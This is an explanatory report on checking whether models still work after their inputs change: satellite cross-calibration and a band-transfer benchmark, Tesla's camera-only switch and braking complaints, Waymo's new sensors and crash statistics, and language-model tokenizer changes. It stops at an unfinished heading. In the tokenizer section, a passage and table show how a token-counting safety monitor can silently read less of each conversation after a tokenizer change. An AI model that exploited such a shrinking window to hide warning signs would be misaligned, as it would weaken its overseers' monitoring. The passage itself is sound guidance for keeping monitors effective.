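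Agreement in average brightness is weaker evidence that a neural network will work with both cameras, because the network may respond to much more than average brightness. *Initial Cross-Calibration of Landsat 8 and Landsat 9* compared only uniform areas and used software to find and exclude edges. Excluding edges makes sense when measuring brightness, because a slight misalignment at the edge of a field would look like a difference between the cameras. But a model that traces roads or field boundaries depends on those edges. Two cameras could also agree perfectly on brightness over a desert and still differ in sharpness or noise.

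The developer of a particular model could run it on these same images, two for each place, and calculate the share of pixels whose labels differ. The error rate there can't have changed by more than that share. But the images cover only a few days in November, when many northern fields are bare, so they would be a poor test for a model of summer crops.

The agreement between two instruments can also change after they are compared. ESA found that some of Sentinel-2A's calibration coefficients rose by up to 0.7% between January 2022 and November 2023, for reasons it was still investigating. That is more than the 0.5% in the Landsat comparison. ESA recalibrates the satellites every month, and the results of its independent image checks remained excellent.

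### Bands the model was not trained on

Some new satellites record different spectral bands from older ones. Most labeled images come from older satellites, so developers would like to train a model on those images and use it on the new data. *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan, Vanyan et al., 2025) measured how well this works.

The benchmark has ten datasets. In four, the model classifies a whole image, for example by type of land cover. In another four, it labels every pixel, for example as flooded or dry. In the last two, it finds what has changed between two images of the same place. Every sample combines ten Sentinel-2 bands with two radar channels from the Sentinel-1 satellite. Radar sends out its own microwaves and records the echo, so its images show roughness and moisture more than colour.

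The team tested thirteen existing models, eight built for satellite images and five for ordinary pictures, along with its own model, χViT. It adapted each model to the tasks in two ways. One retrained the whole model, and the other froze the model and trained only a small new part that produces the answer. This made 28 versions, which the team tested in three settings:

- **Same bands.** The model trains and is tested on red, green and blue, or on all ten Sentinel-2 bands.
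- **No shared bands.** The model trains on red, green and blue and is tested on radar or on three infrared bands, or it trains on all ten bands and is tested on radar.
- **Extra bands.** The test adds near-infrared to red, green and blue, or radar to the ten bands.

No model was trained further before the tests with new bands. The table shows the version with the best average in each setting. ViT-B is a general model trained on everyday photographs, while DOFA and Panopticon are models for satellite images.

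| Training bands → test bands | DOFA | Panopticon, frozen | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour → colour | 59.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Ten bands → ten bands | 63.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| **Average, same bands** | **61.30** | 59.42 | 59.00 |
| Colour → radar | 13.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Ten bands → radar | 13.3 | 20.3 | 16.7 |
| Colour → three infrared bands | 12.5 | 27.7 | 25.4 |
| **Average, no shared bands** | 13.16 | **22.75** | 20.61 |
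| Colour → colour and near-infrared | 50.0 | 44.3 | 54.0 |
| Ten bands → ten bands and radar | 50.3 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| **Average, extra bands** | 50.15 | 50.92 | **56.19** |

These scores are averages of several measures, including accuracy and the overlap between predicted and true areas, so a score of 61.30 does not mean that 61.30% of answers were right. Of the 28 versions, DOFA ranked first when the bands were the same and last when no bands were shared.

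Even 22.75 overstates how much the models could still do. One dataset tests whether a model can tell if an image shows a brick kiln. DOFA scored 98.8% on it with the same bands and 66.37% with no shared bands, with no variation across five training runs. A model that gave every image the same answer would produce that pattern. Most other models also scored close to 66%, so this dataset alone adds about 6.6 points to a typical model's average, even though these scores show no sign of useful skill. On a dataset with ten types of land cover, DOFA's accuracy fell from 97% to 12%, where guessing would give about 10%.

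The radar images contain useful information, so the problem differs from that of the thick CT slices, where information was lost. On a dataset with 17 classes, models trained on optical (reflected-light) images generally scored near the 5.88% expected from guessing when tested on radar. Freezing the models and training only the classifier on labelled radar images raised accuracy to 35% for Panopticon, χViT and CROMA. The models mostly lacked labelled radar examples, so collecting some would help.

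### Zeros and extra bands

To see why the scores fall so far, it helps to look at how a model takes in an image. The first layer of an ordinary image model multiplies each band by a weight and adds the results. In simplified form, for a model trained on colour images:

output = w₁ × red + w₂ × green + w₃ × blue

Radar has only two channels, called VV and VH after the orientation of the waves. Tamazyan and colleagues put them in the first two places and filled the third with zeros:

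output = w₁ × VV + w₂ × VH + w₃ × 0

When a model trained on colour images receives radar data, it multiplies a radar echo by the weight it learned for red light. Filling a missing band with zeros keeps the program running but does not mark the band as missing. Developers usually rescale each band so that its average is 0, so a zero represents average brightness. Three infrared bands require no zeros, but the model still multiplies each one by a weight it learned for a colour.

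On average, every version of the model did worse with extra bands than with its original bands alone, even though it still received everything it had before. For a fourth band, the team gave the model a new weight equal to the average of the existing three. If the existing weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the new weight is 0.1. When each colour has a value of 1, the output from the original bands is 0.3. A bright near-infrared value of 3 adds another 0.3 and doubles the output. The later layers were trained on outputs without this addition, so the doubled value may lead the model to identify a different kind of surface.

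A similar problem arises when a model with twelve input channels is trained on ten bands, with the last two channels filled with zeros, and those two channels later receive radar data. During task training, the weights for these channels were multiplied by zero, so they had no effect on the model's errors and the training could not fit them to radar.

A user can often avoid this loss by leaving out the extra bands. The benchmark images still contain the original bands, unchanged, so removing the new ones would restore the same-band result exactly, raising ViT-B from 56.19 back to 59.00. On a real successor satellite, the shared bands would come from a different camera, so the user would still need a comparison like the one for Landsat. Even then, the model's developer can keep using the old bands until there is enough labelled data to train on the new one.

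### Models that know which band they receive

Some models receive a description of each band along with the image. DOFA receives the band's wavelength, and Panopticon receives the wavelength for optical bands and the polarization for radar. In principle, such a model can treat an unfamiliar band more like known bands with similar wavelengths, instead of applying the weight for red to whichever band comes first in the input.

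χViT uses labels instead. It cuts each band into small patches, processes the patches from all bands with the same weights, and adds a learned label that identifies the band. It learned twelve labels from more than 23 million unlabelled or differently labelled images, including matched optical and radar pictures. Training on a task with colour images leaves the labels for infrared and radar in place, so the model can use them later. But it has no label for a band outside those twelve, so its results say little about a satellite with a completely new kind of band.

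The descriptions alone aren't enough. DOFA had the lowest score of all 28 versions when it moved from colour to infrared, a change that wavelengths describe directly. One likely reason is that its task training used only colour images. Leaves are dark in red light and bright in near-infrared, so a model that learned to recognise a crop from its colours also needs information about how the crop looks in the new band, which the wavelength doesn't provide.

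Panopticon and χViT took the top three places between them in the test with no shared bands. Tamazyan and colleagues suggest that this is because both models were pretrained on varying selections of bands, which may have led them to rely on patterns common to many bands. Freezing the pretrained weights also helped Panopticon, perhaps because retraining the whole model on colour images erased some of what it had learned about other bands. However, freezing helped only five of the fourteen models. The top two scores differed by 0.16 points, and their order changed between training runs.

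Another experiment made a general model, DINOv3, partly colour-blind by using the same input weights for every band. On one flood dataset, its score on radar rose from 28.8 to 43.5, but its score on infrared fell from 40.7 to 29.6. On the dataset with 17 classes, both improved, while accuracy on ordinary colour images fell from 60.8% to 54.3%. The team sees this as a sign that ignoring wavelength makes a model rely more on shapes and textures, which carry over better to a new sensor. The infrared result on floods doesn't fit that explanation well. The change clearly reduced performance on the bands the model was trained on in all three datasets tested.

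### How far the benchmark reaches

Only the optical-to-radar tests switch from one satellite to another. The other tests rearrange bands within Sentinel-2. Tamazyan and colleagues describe them as proxies for a move to newer satellites, such as Planet's SuperDove, which shares some bands with Sentinel-2 and adds others, or SatVu's HotSat, which records heat.

The bands in a Sentinel-2 image come from the same instrument at the same moment, so the proxies leave out differences in sharpness, noise, viewing angle and time of day. A real satellite with extra bands could therefore cause a larger loss than the benchmark found. For SuperDove, the tests with no shared bands may instead overstate the loss, because a model could still use the bands the two satellites share. Even the infrared test is a distant substitute for HotSat, because Sentinel-2's infrared bands record reflected sunlight, whereas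 a thermal camera records heat given off by the ground.

The benchmark also contains only stationary objects, because matched optical and radar images of moving objects are very hard to find. Its scores therefore don't measure performance on ships or vehicles.

### A smaller loss across commercial satellites

A change of satellite can be less damaging when the bands and the task stay similar. *SwiftGS* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates ground and building heights from several satellite images of the same place. They report training it on images from the WorldView-3 satellite and testing it on images from two other satellites without further training. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the estimated heights and heights measured by laser.

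| Satellite | Width of a pixel on the ground | Average height error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView-3 | 0.31 m | 1.22 m | |
| WorldView-2 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m | 8.2% |
| GeoEye-1 | 0.41 m | 1.37 m | 12.3% |

Coarser pixels do not explain the whole pattern, because GeoEye-1 has finer pixels than WorldView-2 but a larger error. Both losses are small, possibly because the model works out height largely from how a place looks from different angles and so depends less on exact colours than a crop classifier does. Each picture also comes with a description of the camera's geometry, and the team rescaled brightness with figures specific to each sensor. Much of the difference between satellites may therefore disappear before the image reaches the model, as the Sentinel-2 offset does after the subtraction.

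The evidence has a serious weakness because Fu and colleagues list images from all three satellites in the training data, which contradicts the claim that the model trained only on WorldView-3. If the list is right, the test measures performance on satellites the model was trained on, and performance could drop more on a new one.

The differences are also small beside others in the same paper. Without the optional adjustment to each scene, the error is 1.24 m in one of the paper's comparisons and 1.36 m in another, a wider gap than the one between WorldView-3 and WorldView-2. The error varied far more with the type of scene, from 1.18 m in standard conditions to 2.34 m among dense high-rise buildings and 2.89 m over water. A few more towers or lakes in the GeoEye-1 pictures could account for the whole 12.3%. Separating the effect of the satellite from the effect of the scene would take pictures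 of the same places from all three satellites, and a model that had never trained on pictures from the two new ones.

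## Cars that change their cameras, radar and lidar

Carmakers have a harder job checking a replacement sensor than Landsat's operators did, because the failures that matter most are rare. The two Landsat satellites could photograph the same ground at almost the same moment, and every pixel helped to measure the difference between their cameras. A car with a new camera may drive well for millions of miles before it meets a situation it handles worse than it did with the old one.

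Cars with automated driving functions rely mainly on some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record images that can be used to read signs and traffic signals. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, even in darkness or fog. Lidar does much the same with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional picture. In 2021, Tesla removed radar from some of its cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, later redesigned all three kinds of sensor at once.

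### Tesla drops its radar

From 27 April 2021, Tesla built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar, NECN reported. Tesla Vision, a camera system, replaced the radar and supported cruise control, lane-keeping and two safety functions: forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, shows check marks on its website for each model's safety features. It removed the marks for forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two kinds of emergency braking from the new cars. The agency says in ABC 17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings* that it had "no test results for Tesla's recent changes". It gives a check mark only if it has verified a feature or the maker reports that the feature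 meets NHTSA's criteria. The marks also cover only the production range of the vehicles tested, according to Electrek.

A missing mark therefore meant that evidence was missing, not that the car had failed a test. Teslarati quotes Tesla's statement that the features were active and awaiting new ratings. But Tesla had warned that it might deliver some cars with features limited or inactive. *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021) reports that Tesla temporarily capped its lane-keeping function at 75 mph and made the car leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

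The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had told Tesla before the change that the institute would need to test the camera-only system. It withdrew its highest award from the new Model 3 but kept it for cars with radar. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, also withdrew its award and cut the car's score from 78 to 75. Its head of car testing said he could not judge whether the new system was better or worse.

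IIHS needed new evidence only for the functions that had used the radar, and it kept most of its other results. Its crash protection ratings for the Model 3 come mainly from 2019 cars, and IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* applies them to cars from 2017 to at least 2023, with or without radar. This is reasonable because removing the radar does not weaken the car's structure. The headlight rating changes at the start of 2021, when Tesla fitted different headlights.

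### What the track test measured

IIHS retested the Model 3 in June 2021. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* reports that the car earned "Superior", the top grade, for avoiding other vehicles and "Advanced", the next grade down, for avoiding pedestrians. The radar version had earned the same grades, and IIHS and Consumer Reports both restored their awards. The Model Y, which also used cameras alone, had no IIHS award at the time. IIHS tested it separately and gave it the award in December.

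The table compares the radar version with the camera version, after a later software update.

| Track test | With radar | Cameras only, later software |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both collisions | Avoided both collisions |
| Child crossing, 12 mph | Slowed by 3 mph | Avoided the collision |
| Child crossing, 25 mph | Slowed by 5 mph | Avoided the collision |
| Adult crossing, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided both collisions | Avoided both collisions |
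| Adult walking along the road, 25 mph | Avoided the collision | Avoided the collision |
| Adult walking along the road, 37 mph | Slowed by 34 mph | Avoided the collision |

The table compares two combinations of sensor and software, so it cannot isolate the effect of the sensor. The camera system earned only "Advanced" for pedestrians in June, and IIHS (2021) credits the later rise to "Superior" to the software update. Both versions got a perfect result in the vehicle test, but the grade would not show if one had stopped with much less room to spare.

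Every test also put something in front of the car, so the retest measured whether the car warns and brakes when it should (sensitivity, as in the screening clinic) but not whether it keeps going when the road is clear (specificity). A car that braked hard at shadows could have passed all eight tests. The pedestrian tests took place in daylight, and no test exceeded 37 mph.

Buyers were already driving the new cars before any independent body had tested them. A build date identifies a car's hardware but not its full configuration, because Tesla changes software after delivery. Consumer Reports says some owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day after an update in 2018. NHTSA still ties results to build dates. When the 2026 Model Y passed its new driver-assistance tests, the agency limited the result to cars made on or after 12 November 2025. A later update could still change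 how those cars brake.

### Complaints about sudden braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars braking suddenly at highway speed for no apparent reason, which is often called phantom braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints received over nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, an estimated 416,000 vehicles. The investigation eventually covered 695,000 cars.

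NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), a car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

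The complaints were about braking with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on. NHTSA treats this braking as separate from automatic emergency braking, the function IIHS had retested. The IIHS result may therefore have been correct even though the complaints concerned other functions that used the cameras.

It is unclear whether removing the radar caused the problem. NHTSA found that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move to cameras alone in mid-2021. But complaints to the agency began rising in November, about six months after the first cars without radar. Complaints also coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, all of which may have prompted owners to report older incidents. In February and March 2022, Tesla issued software updates aimed at the braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first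 half of 2026, although Tesla had not put the radar back. Better software may explain the fall, or owners may have stopped reporting.

The 2021 model year includes cars built with and without radar. Comparing their rates of sudden braking per mile, on the same software version and similar roads, would have tested the explanation much more directly. NHTSA's closing notice includes no such comparison.

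### Waymo's sixth-generation sensors

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the fifth had 29 cameras and five lidars. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it was starting driverless operation with the new system on a new vehicle, the Ojai. The first passengers were employees and their guests.

More has changed than the number of sensors. The new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors, the lidars illuminate the scene and process their data differently, and the radars use new algorithms. Most of these changes provide the same signal from a different source, as with two brands of medical scanner. Using fewer cameras might also remove information. If each camera covers a wider area, dirt on one lens could hide more of the road. Waymo says the new cameras see better than the old ones, cleaning systems keep them clear, and lidar and radar compensate when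 a camera's view is limited.

Waymo presents the system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles. When it unveiled the sensors, it claimed that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces" the miles needed to train and validate the models that drive its cars. Old recordings can be useful for training the models even if they fit the new sensors imperfectly, because a later test will show whether the training worked. But an old mile counts toward validation only to the extent that the new car would have driven it as safely.

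### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, describes how the company approves a release. It defines a configuration as particular hardware and software integrated into a particular vehicle for a given use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* states that the same analysis applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms.

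The table summarises the twelve criteria. The last column is an inference about a new sensor suite, which the paper does not work through.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What new sensors affect |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse | New parts can fail in new ways |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | New hardware may have new weaknesses |
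| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its checks | Sensor requirements need new checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference driver | The conflicts carry over, but the results do not |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Crashes of older cars may be less relevant |
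| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | False detections could cause more stops |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules | The rules carry over, but the ability to read signs may not |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Small or partly hidden people may be harder or easier to detect |
| High severity assessment | Situations with a high potential for injury | New blind spots could add situations |
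| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome | Fixes for old bugs may need rechecking |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Remaining risks need a new assessment |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with the option of suspending service | Alarms set for the old sensors may not fit |

Waymo's list covers the kind of fault that Tesla's track test left out, because braking for no reason would count as impeded progress, which includes slowing.

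For these assessments, Waymo combines tests of the new configuration with road data from earlier ones that remain "behaviorally relevant". That criterion is crucial when sensors change, but Favarò and colleagues do not explain how to decide whether old data meet it. They say only that a new sensor suite may prompt extra reviews. They also omit the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore judge whether Waymo's choice of measures is sensible, but not what results it requires.

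The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result. Failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a deployment, though single events have blocked whole deployments.

### Bench tests, simulation and gradual release

Waymo tests new hardware from single components up to the whole system, then adds road driving and simulation. A component test can show whether a camera resolves a small object at a given distance, which matters because software can't recover detail the camera misses. Even if the camera passes, the driving software may still misread its images, as the cancer model did with upgraded mammograms.

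Simulation can present dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running candidate software through a set of scenarios and counting collisions and serious injuries. Waymo reuses some scenarios from earlier releases and creates others when the driving conditions change. Reusing a scenario makes sense because an event such as a car running a red light is the same whichever sensors observe it.

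The old score does not carry over to the new sensors. In the notation used earlier, the software receives g(z) for scenario z, so the simulator has to reproduce what the new sensors would record. If a simulator skipped the sensors and gave the software a perfect list of nearby objects, the old and new cars would get identical scores even if the new one detected almost nothing at night. Simulated miles are good evidence for a new sensor suite only if the simulator's output matches real recordings from that suite.

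Gradual release limits the harm if these predictions are wrong. Waymo can introduce a release to part of the fleet, cap its total mileage and choose how many miles to allow in each city. If a new system caused about 12 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the rate for US traffic, a cap of one million miles would limit expected deaths to 0.12. Monitoring then shows whether performance matches the figures used to approve the release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already includes this step.

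Waymo also repeats part of this process when it moves the same generation of sensors to another vehicle. In July 2026, it began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with its sixth-generation system and a specialist on board, even though the Ojai was already driving with that system and no specialist.

### Crash data for the new system

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures combine its hardware generations because, Waymo explains, dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. That is true, but the combined rates could hide a worse result for the newest system, which has driven only some of the miles.

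Outsiders cannot easily calculate a crash rate for Waymo's new system alone. Waymo publishes a list of crashes, but its mileage file gives totals by location rather than by system.

An independent study supports the claim that Waymo's older cars crash less often than people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, before the sixth generation drove without a human. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, so even with older hardware the result depended on where the cars drove.

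### The 3/n rule

How far would the new cars have to drive to prove themselves without help from the old ones? Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a system is no worse, 3/n must be at most 1.2 per 100 million, where n is the number of miles driven. This requires 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million miles if one death occurs. The national average is a rough standard for a taxi service on city streets, and Waymo recommends local comparisons.

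Even a good system can easily fail this test. A system with exactly the average death rate would have a mean of three deaths in 250 million miles, and only a 5% chance of none. The chance of no deaths is 22% at half the average rate and 74% at a tenth of it.

Less serious crashes are more common, so a test based on them takes less driving. The table uses Waymo's benchmark rates for human drivers. Its last column gives the chance that a system as safe as Waymo's pooled fleet would drive the whole distance without such a crash.

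| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Chance of a clean record at Waymo's pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 58% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 58% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 86% |

A fleet could cover these distances fairly quickly, since Waymo drives millions of miles a week. But matching human drivers is a much lower standard than matching the previous generation. Waymo's figures work out to only about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles. If the new sensors tripled that rate, the new fleet would still have a 62% chance of driving 14 million miles without such a crash, and would then appear at least as safe as human drivers. Ruling out any increase would take about 271 million miles without such a crash, as many as Waymo has driven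 so far.

### Borrowing miles from older cars

A company cannot drive 250 million miles with every new sensor suite before deciding whether to use it. A fleet that drove one million miles a week would need almost five years, and each software update in that time would change the configuration again. If old evidence never counted, even a clearly better camera would reset the mileage count to zero. Waymo therefore has to use some evidence from earlier cars, and the dispute is about how much.

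Statisticians can count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one, a method known as a power prior. If neither generation has had a death, the upper limit on the death rate becomes:

3 / (new miles + w × old miles)

Take 200 million old miles, and assume for the example that they were free of deaths. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. The new cars would then need this many miles without a death to match the US average:

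| Value of each old mile (w) | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million |
| 0.5 | 150 million |
| 0.1 | 230 million |
| 0 | 250 million |

The choice of w can therefore change the requirement fivefold. Death counts can't be used to choose w, because by the time the new fleet had enough deaths to compare, it would no longer need the old miles, so a high value has to be justified with other evidence.

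Miles driven with the old sensors are better evidence about some parts of the risk than others. They remain good evidence of how often other drivers run red lights in the same city, because that depends on the roads. They may also indicate how the car responds to a hazard it has detected, provided the planning software is the same and the new vehicle brakes and steers at least as well. They are weakest as evidence of whether the car detects the hazard, because that depends directly on the new sensors.

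Engineers could test detection by mounting both sets of sensors on one car, driving it through traffic and comparing what the software detects and what it would do with each set. Waymo's two announcements of the sixth-generation system contain no results from such a paired test. A paired test in ordinary driving would also leave much uncertainty about the rate of dangerous disagreements between the two sets, because the 3/n rule applies to them too. If none occurred in a million miles, the rate could still be three per million miles, or 250 times the average death rate. Most of those disagreements would not kill anyone, but the test alone could not show how many would.

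Engineers would therefore need to concentrate on dangerous situations. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Repeating this with an accurate simulation of the new sensors would provide relevant evidence without waiting for fatal crashes on the road. Road monitoring would still matter because the simulations would not reveal a new kind of crash that only the new sensors cause.

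The value of w should vary by type of crash. If another driver hits a stationary Waymo from behind at a red light, the crash would probably have happened with either set of sensors, so old miles should get a high weight. They should get a low weight for detecting a pedestrian at night. Pedestrian injuries are common enough to measure using the new cars' miles alone. Human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had 7. By the 3/n rule, about 9 million miles without a pedestrian injury would be enough to show that the new cars injure pedestrians no more often than human drivers do.

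## Changing how text is encoded for a language model

The interface that turns text into numbers for a language model is software, so a developer can run the same sentence through the old and new versions and compare the results number by number. Waymo's sensors don't allow this, because nobody can calculate exactly what the old ones would have recorded on a street where only the new ones were used. Differences in how text is encoded are therefore easy to find, but their effect on the model is still hard to predict.

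### From characters to vectors

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into the units (tokens) that a language model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of values, often thousands long) in a table it learned during training. All its later calculations start from these vectors.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). To build such a tokenizer, software splits a large collection of text into bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take two or more. The software then joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so a given text always produces the same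 tokens.

Tokenizers built from different collections of text learn different joins. For example, a tokenizer that learned to join l+o, lo+w, e+s and es+t, in that order, would split "lowest" into "low" and "est". One that learned w+e, we+s, wes+t and l+o would split it into "lo" and "west". The table shows how both tokenizers encode a whole sentence, using invented numbers and leaving out the spaces.

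| "Give the lowest dose" | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Give, the, low, est, dose | Give, the, lo, west, do, se |
| Token numbers | 41, 7, 305, 88, 912 | 19, 3, 640, 2210, 56, 731 |
| Vectors looked up | Rows 41, 7, 305, 88, 912 | Rows 19, 3, 640, 2210, 56, 731 |
| Length | 5 tokens | 6 tokens |

If someone connected the new tokenizer to the old model and changed nothing else, the model would look up row 19 of its old table for "Give", and that row might hold the vector for a semicolon. The output would be nonsense, and users would notice at once.

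Both sets of tokens contain the whole sentence, so this is a reversible re-encoding, like the Sentinel-2 offset. A converter could turn the new tokens back into text and encode it with the old tokenizer, and every earlier result would still hold. But the new tokenizer would then have no effect, so a developer who wants its benefits, such as fewer tokens for a language that the old one split into tiny pieces, has to change the model too.

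### A new model or a refitted one

One option is to train a new model with the new tokenizer from the start. This model has only ever seen text split the new way, so the new splits don't disrupt it. But the old model's test results don't apply to it, because it is a different model.

The other option is to fit the new tokenizer to an existing model. Developers do this to serve a new language or to combine models that have different vocabularies. For tokens that both vocabularies contain, they can keep the model's existing vectors. Each remaining token needs a new vector, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, explain a common way to build one when a second model, the donor, already has the token. Software first approximates the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for a few shared tokens. For example:

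donor's "west" ≈ 0.7 × donor's "north" + 0.4 × donor's "coast"

It then applies the same weights to the vectors of the model that is receiving the token:

new "west" = 0.7 × own "north" + 0.4 × own "coast"

Many models have a second table for choosing the next token, and it needs new rows too. Some developers use the new rows as they are, and others use them only as a starting point for further training. Liu, Yu and colleagues show that fitting a tokenizer this way can introduce faults into the model.

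### Loss per token and bits per byte

Developers often track a language model's loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 14%, and a loss of 1.6 nats to 20%.

This average depends on the size of the tokens. In a sentence about medicine, "se" may be very easy to predict after "do". A tokenizer that splits "dose" into these two tokens therefore adds an easy token and lowers the average, even if the model predicts the whole word no better than before.

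Bits per byte removes this effect by spreading the loss over the text instead of the tokens:

bits per byte = loss / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The table compares two models on the same invented text.

| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 16,000 bytes | 16,000 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3.2 |
| Number of tokens | 4,000 | 5,000 |
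| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Loss for the whole text | 8,000 nats | 8,000 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The loss per token is 20% lower with the new tokenizer, but both models give the text exactly the same probability, so there is no gain. Perplexity, another common measure, is even more misleading. It equals e raised to the loss per token, so it falls by a third, from 7.4 to 5.0. A training contest documented on Mintlify avoids the problem by ranking entries on bits per byte.

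The comparison works only if both models read the same text, because some texts are harder to predict than others. It can also make a model look slightly worse than it is. A model could in principle produce "lowest" as "low" and "est" or letter by letter, but the usual calculation counts only the standard split and leaves out the small probability of the others. Zheng and colleagues note that many researchers would add up the probabilities of all the possible splits.

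Scores that count correct answers remain comparable unless a length limit cuts some answers short, but speeds in tokens per second are no longer comparable. At the same number of tokens per second, the new model in the table takes 25% longer than the old one to write the same text.

### Limits that count tokens

Many settings used with a model limit the number of tokens, and a new tokenizer changes how much text fits within each limit. The same text takes about 30% more tokens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tells developers that the new tokenizer requires no code changes, but that anything they measure or budget in tokens will shift. The table applies the 30% increase to four limits. The first is Anthropic's and the others are invented.

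| Limit | Text it now holds, in old tokens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tokens of input and output | 769,000 | A long file no longer fits |
| 1,000 tokens per answer | 769 | Answers break off before the end |
| A monitor that reads the last 2,000 tokens | 1,538 | The monitor misses an earlier warning sign |
| 10 million tokens a day | 7.7 million | The service stops earlier in the day |

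The shorter monitoring window is the easiest of these to overlook, because a monitor that reads less of each conversation still runs normally and may raise fewer alarms. In contrast, a file that doesn't fit usually causes an error, and users complain about answers that break off. Whether the window shrinks depends on which tokenizer counts the tokens. If the monitor is a separate model with its own tokenizer, it reads as much text as before.

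Costs also change. Anthropic lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5, which is 33% less than the $3 for Sonnet 4.6. But a text that used to take a million tokens now takes 1.3 million and costs $2.60, so the saving on the same text is 13%.

An average of 30% may not hold for a particular user. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, reports that when Anthropic changed the tokenizer of a larger model, Opus 4.7, it said the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. A limit with 20% to spare would be safe for some kinds of text and too low for others. Developers can check by counting the tokens in their own saved texts with both tokenizers, which is quick and doesn't require the model to generate a response.

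That count isolates the tokenizer's effect, which comparing bills or truncated answers can't do because Sonnet 5 also reasons before it answers unless a developer turns this off. The reasoning counts toward the answer limit, and the same request on Sonnet 4.6 ran without it. Microsoft (2026) measured token use on software design tasks and found that most Sonnet 4.6 runs on the simpler tasks used 14,000 to 45,000 tokens. Two Sonnet 5 runs of a single task used 16,000 and 6.6 million tokens. A tokenizer that adds 30% cannot explain a 400-fold difference, and raising a cost cap by 30% would not have covered it.

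Upgrading from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 may not require recounting tokens, because both models use the same tokenizer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. A user who moves directly from Sonnet 4.6 to 5.5 will still see the full increase in token count.

### The same text, split differently

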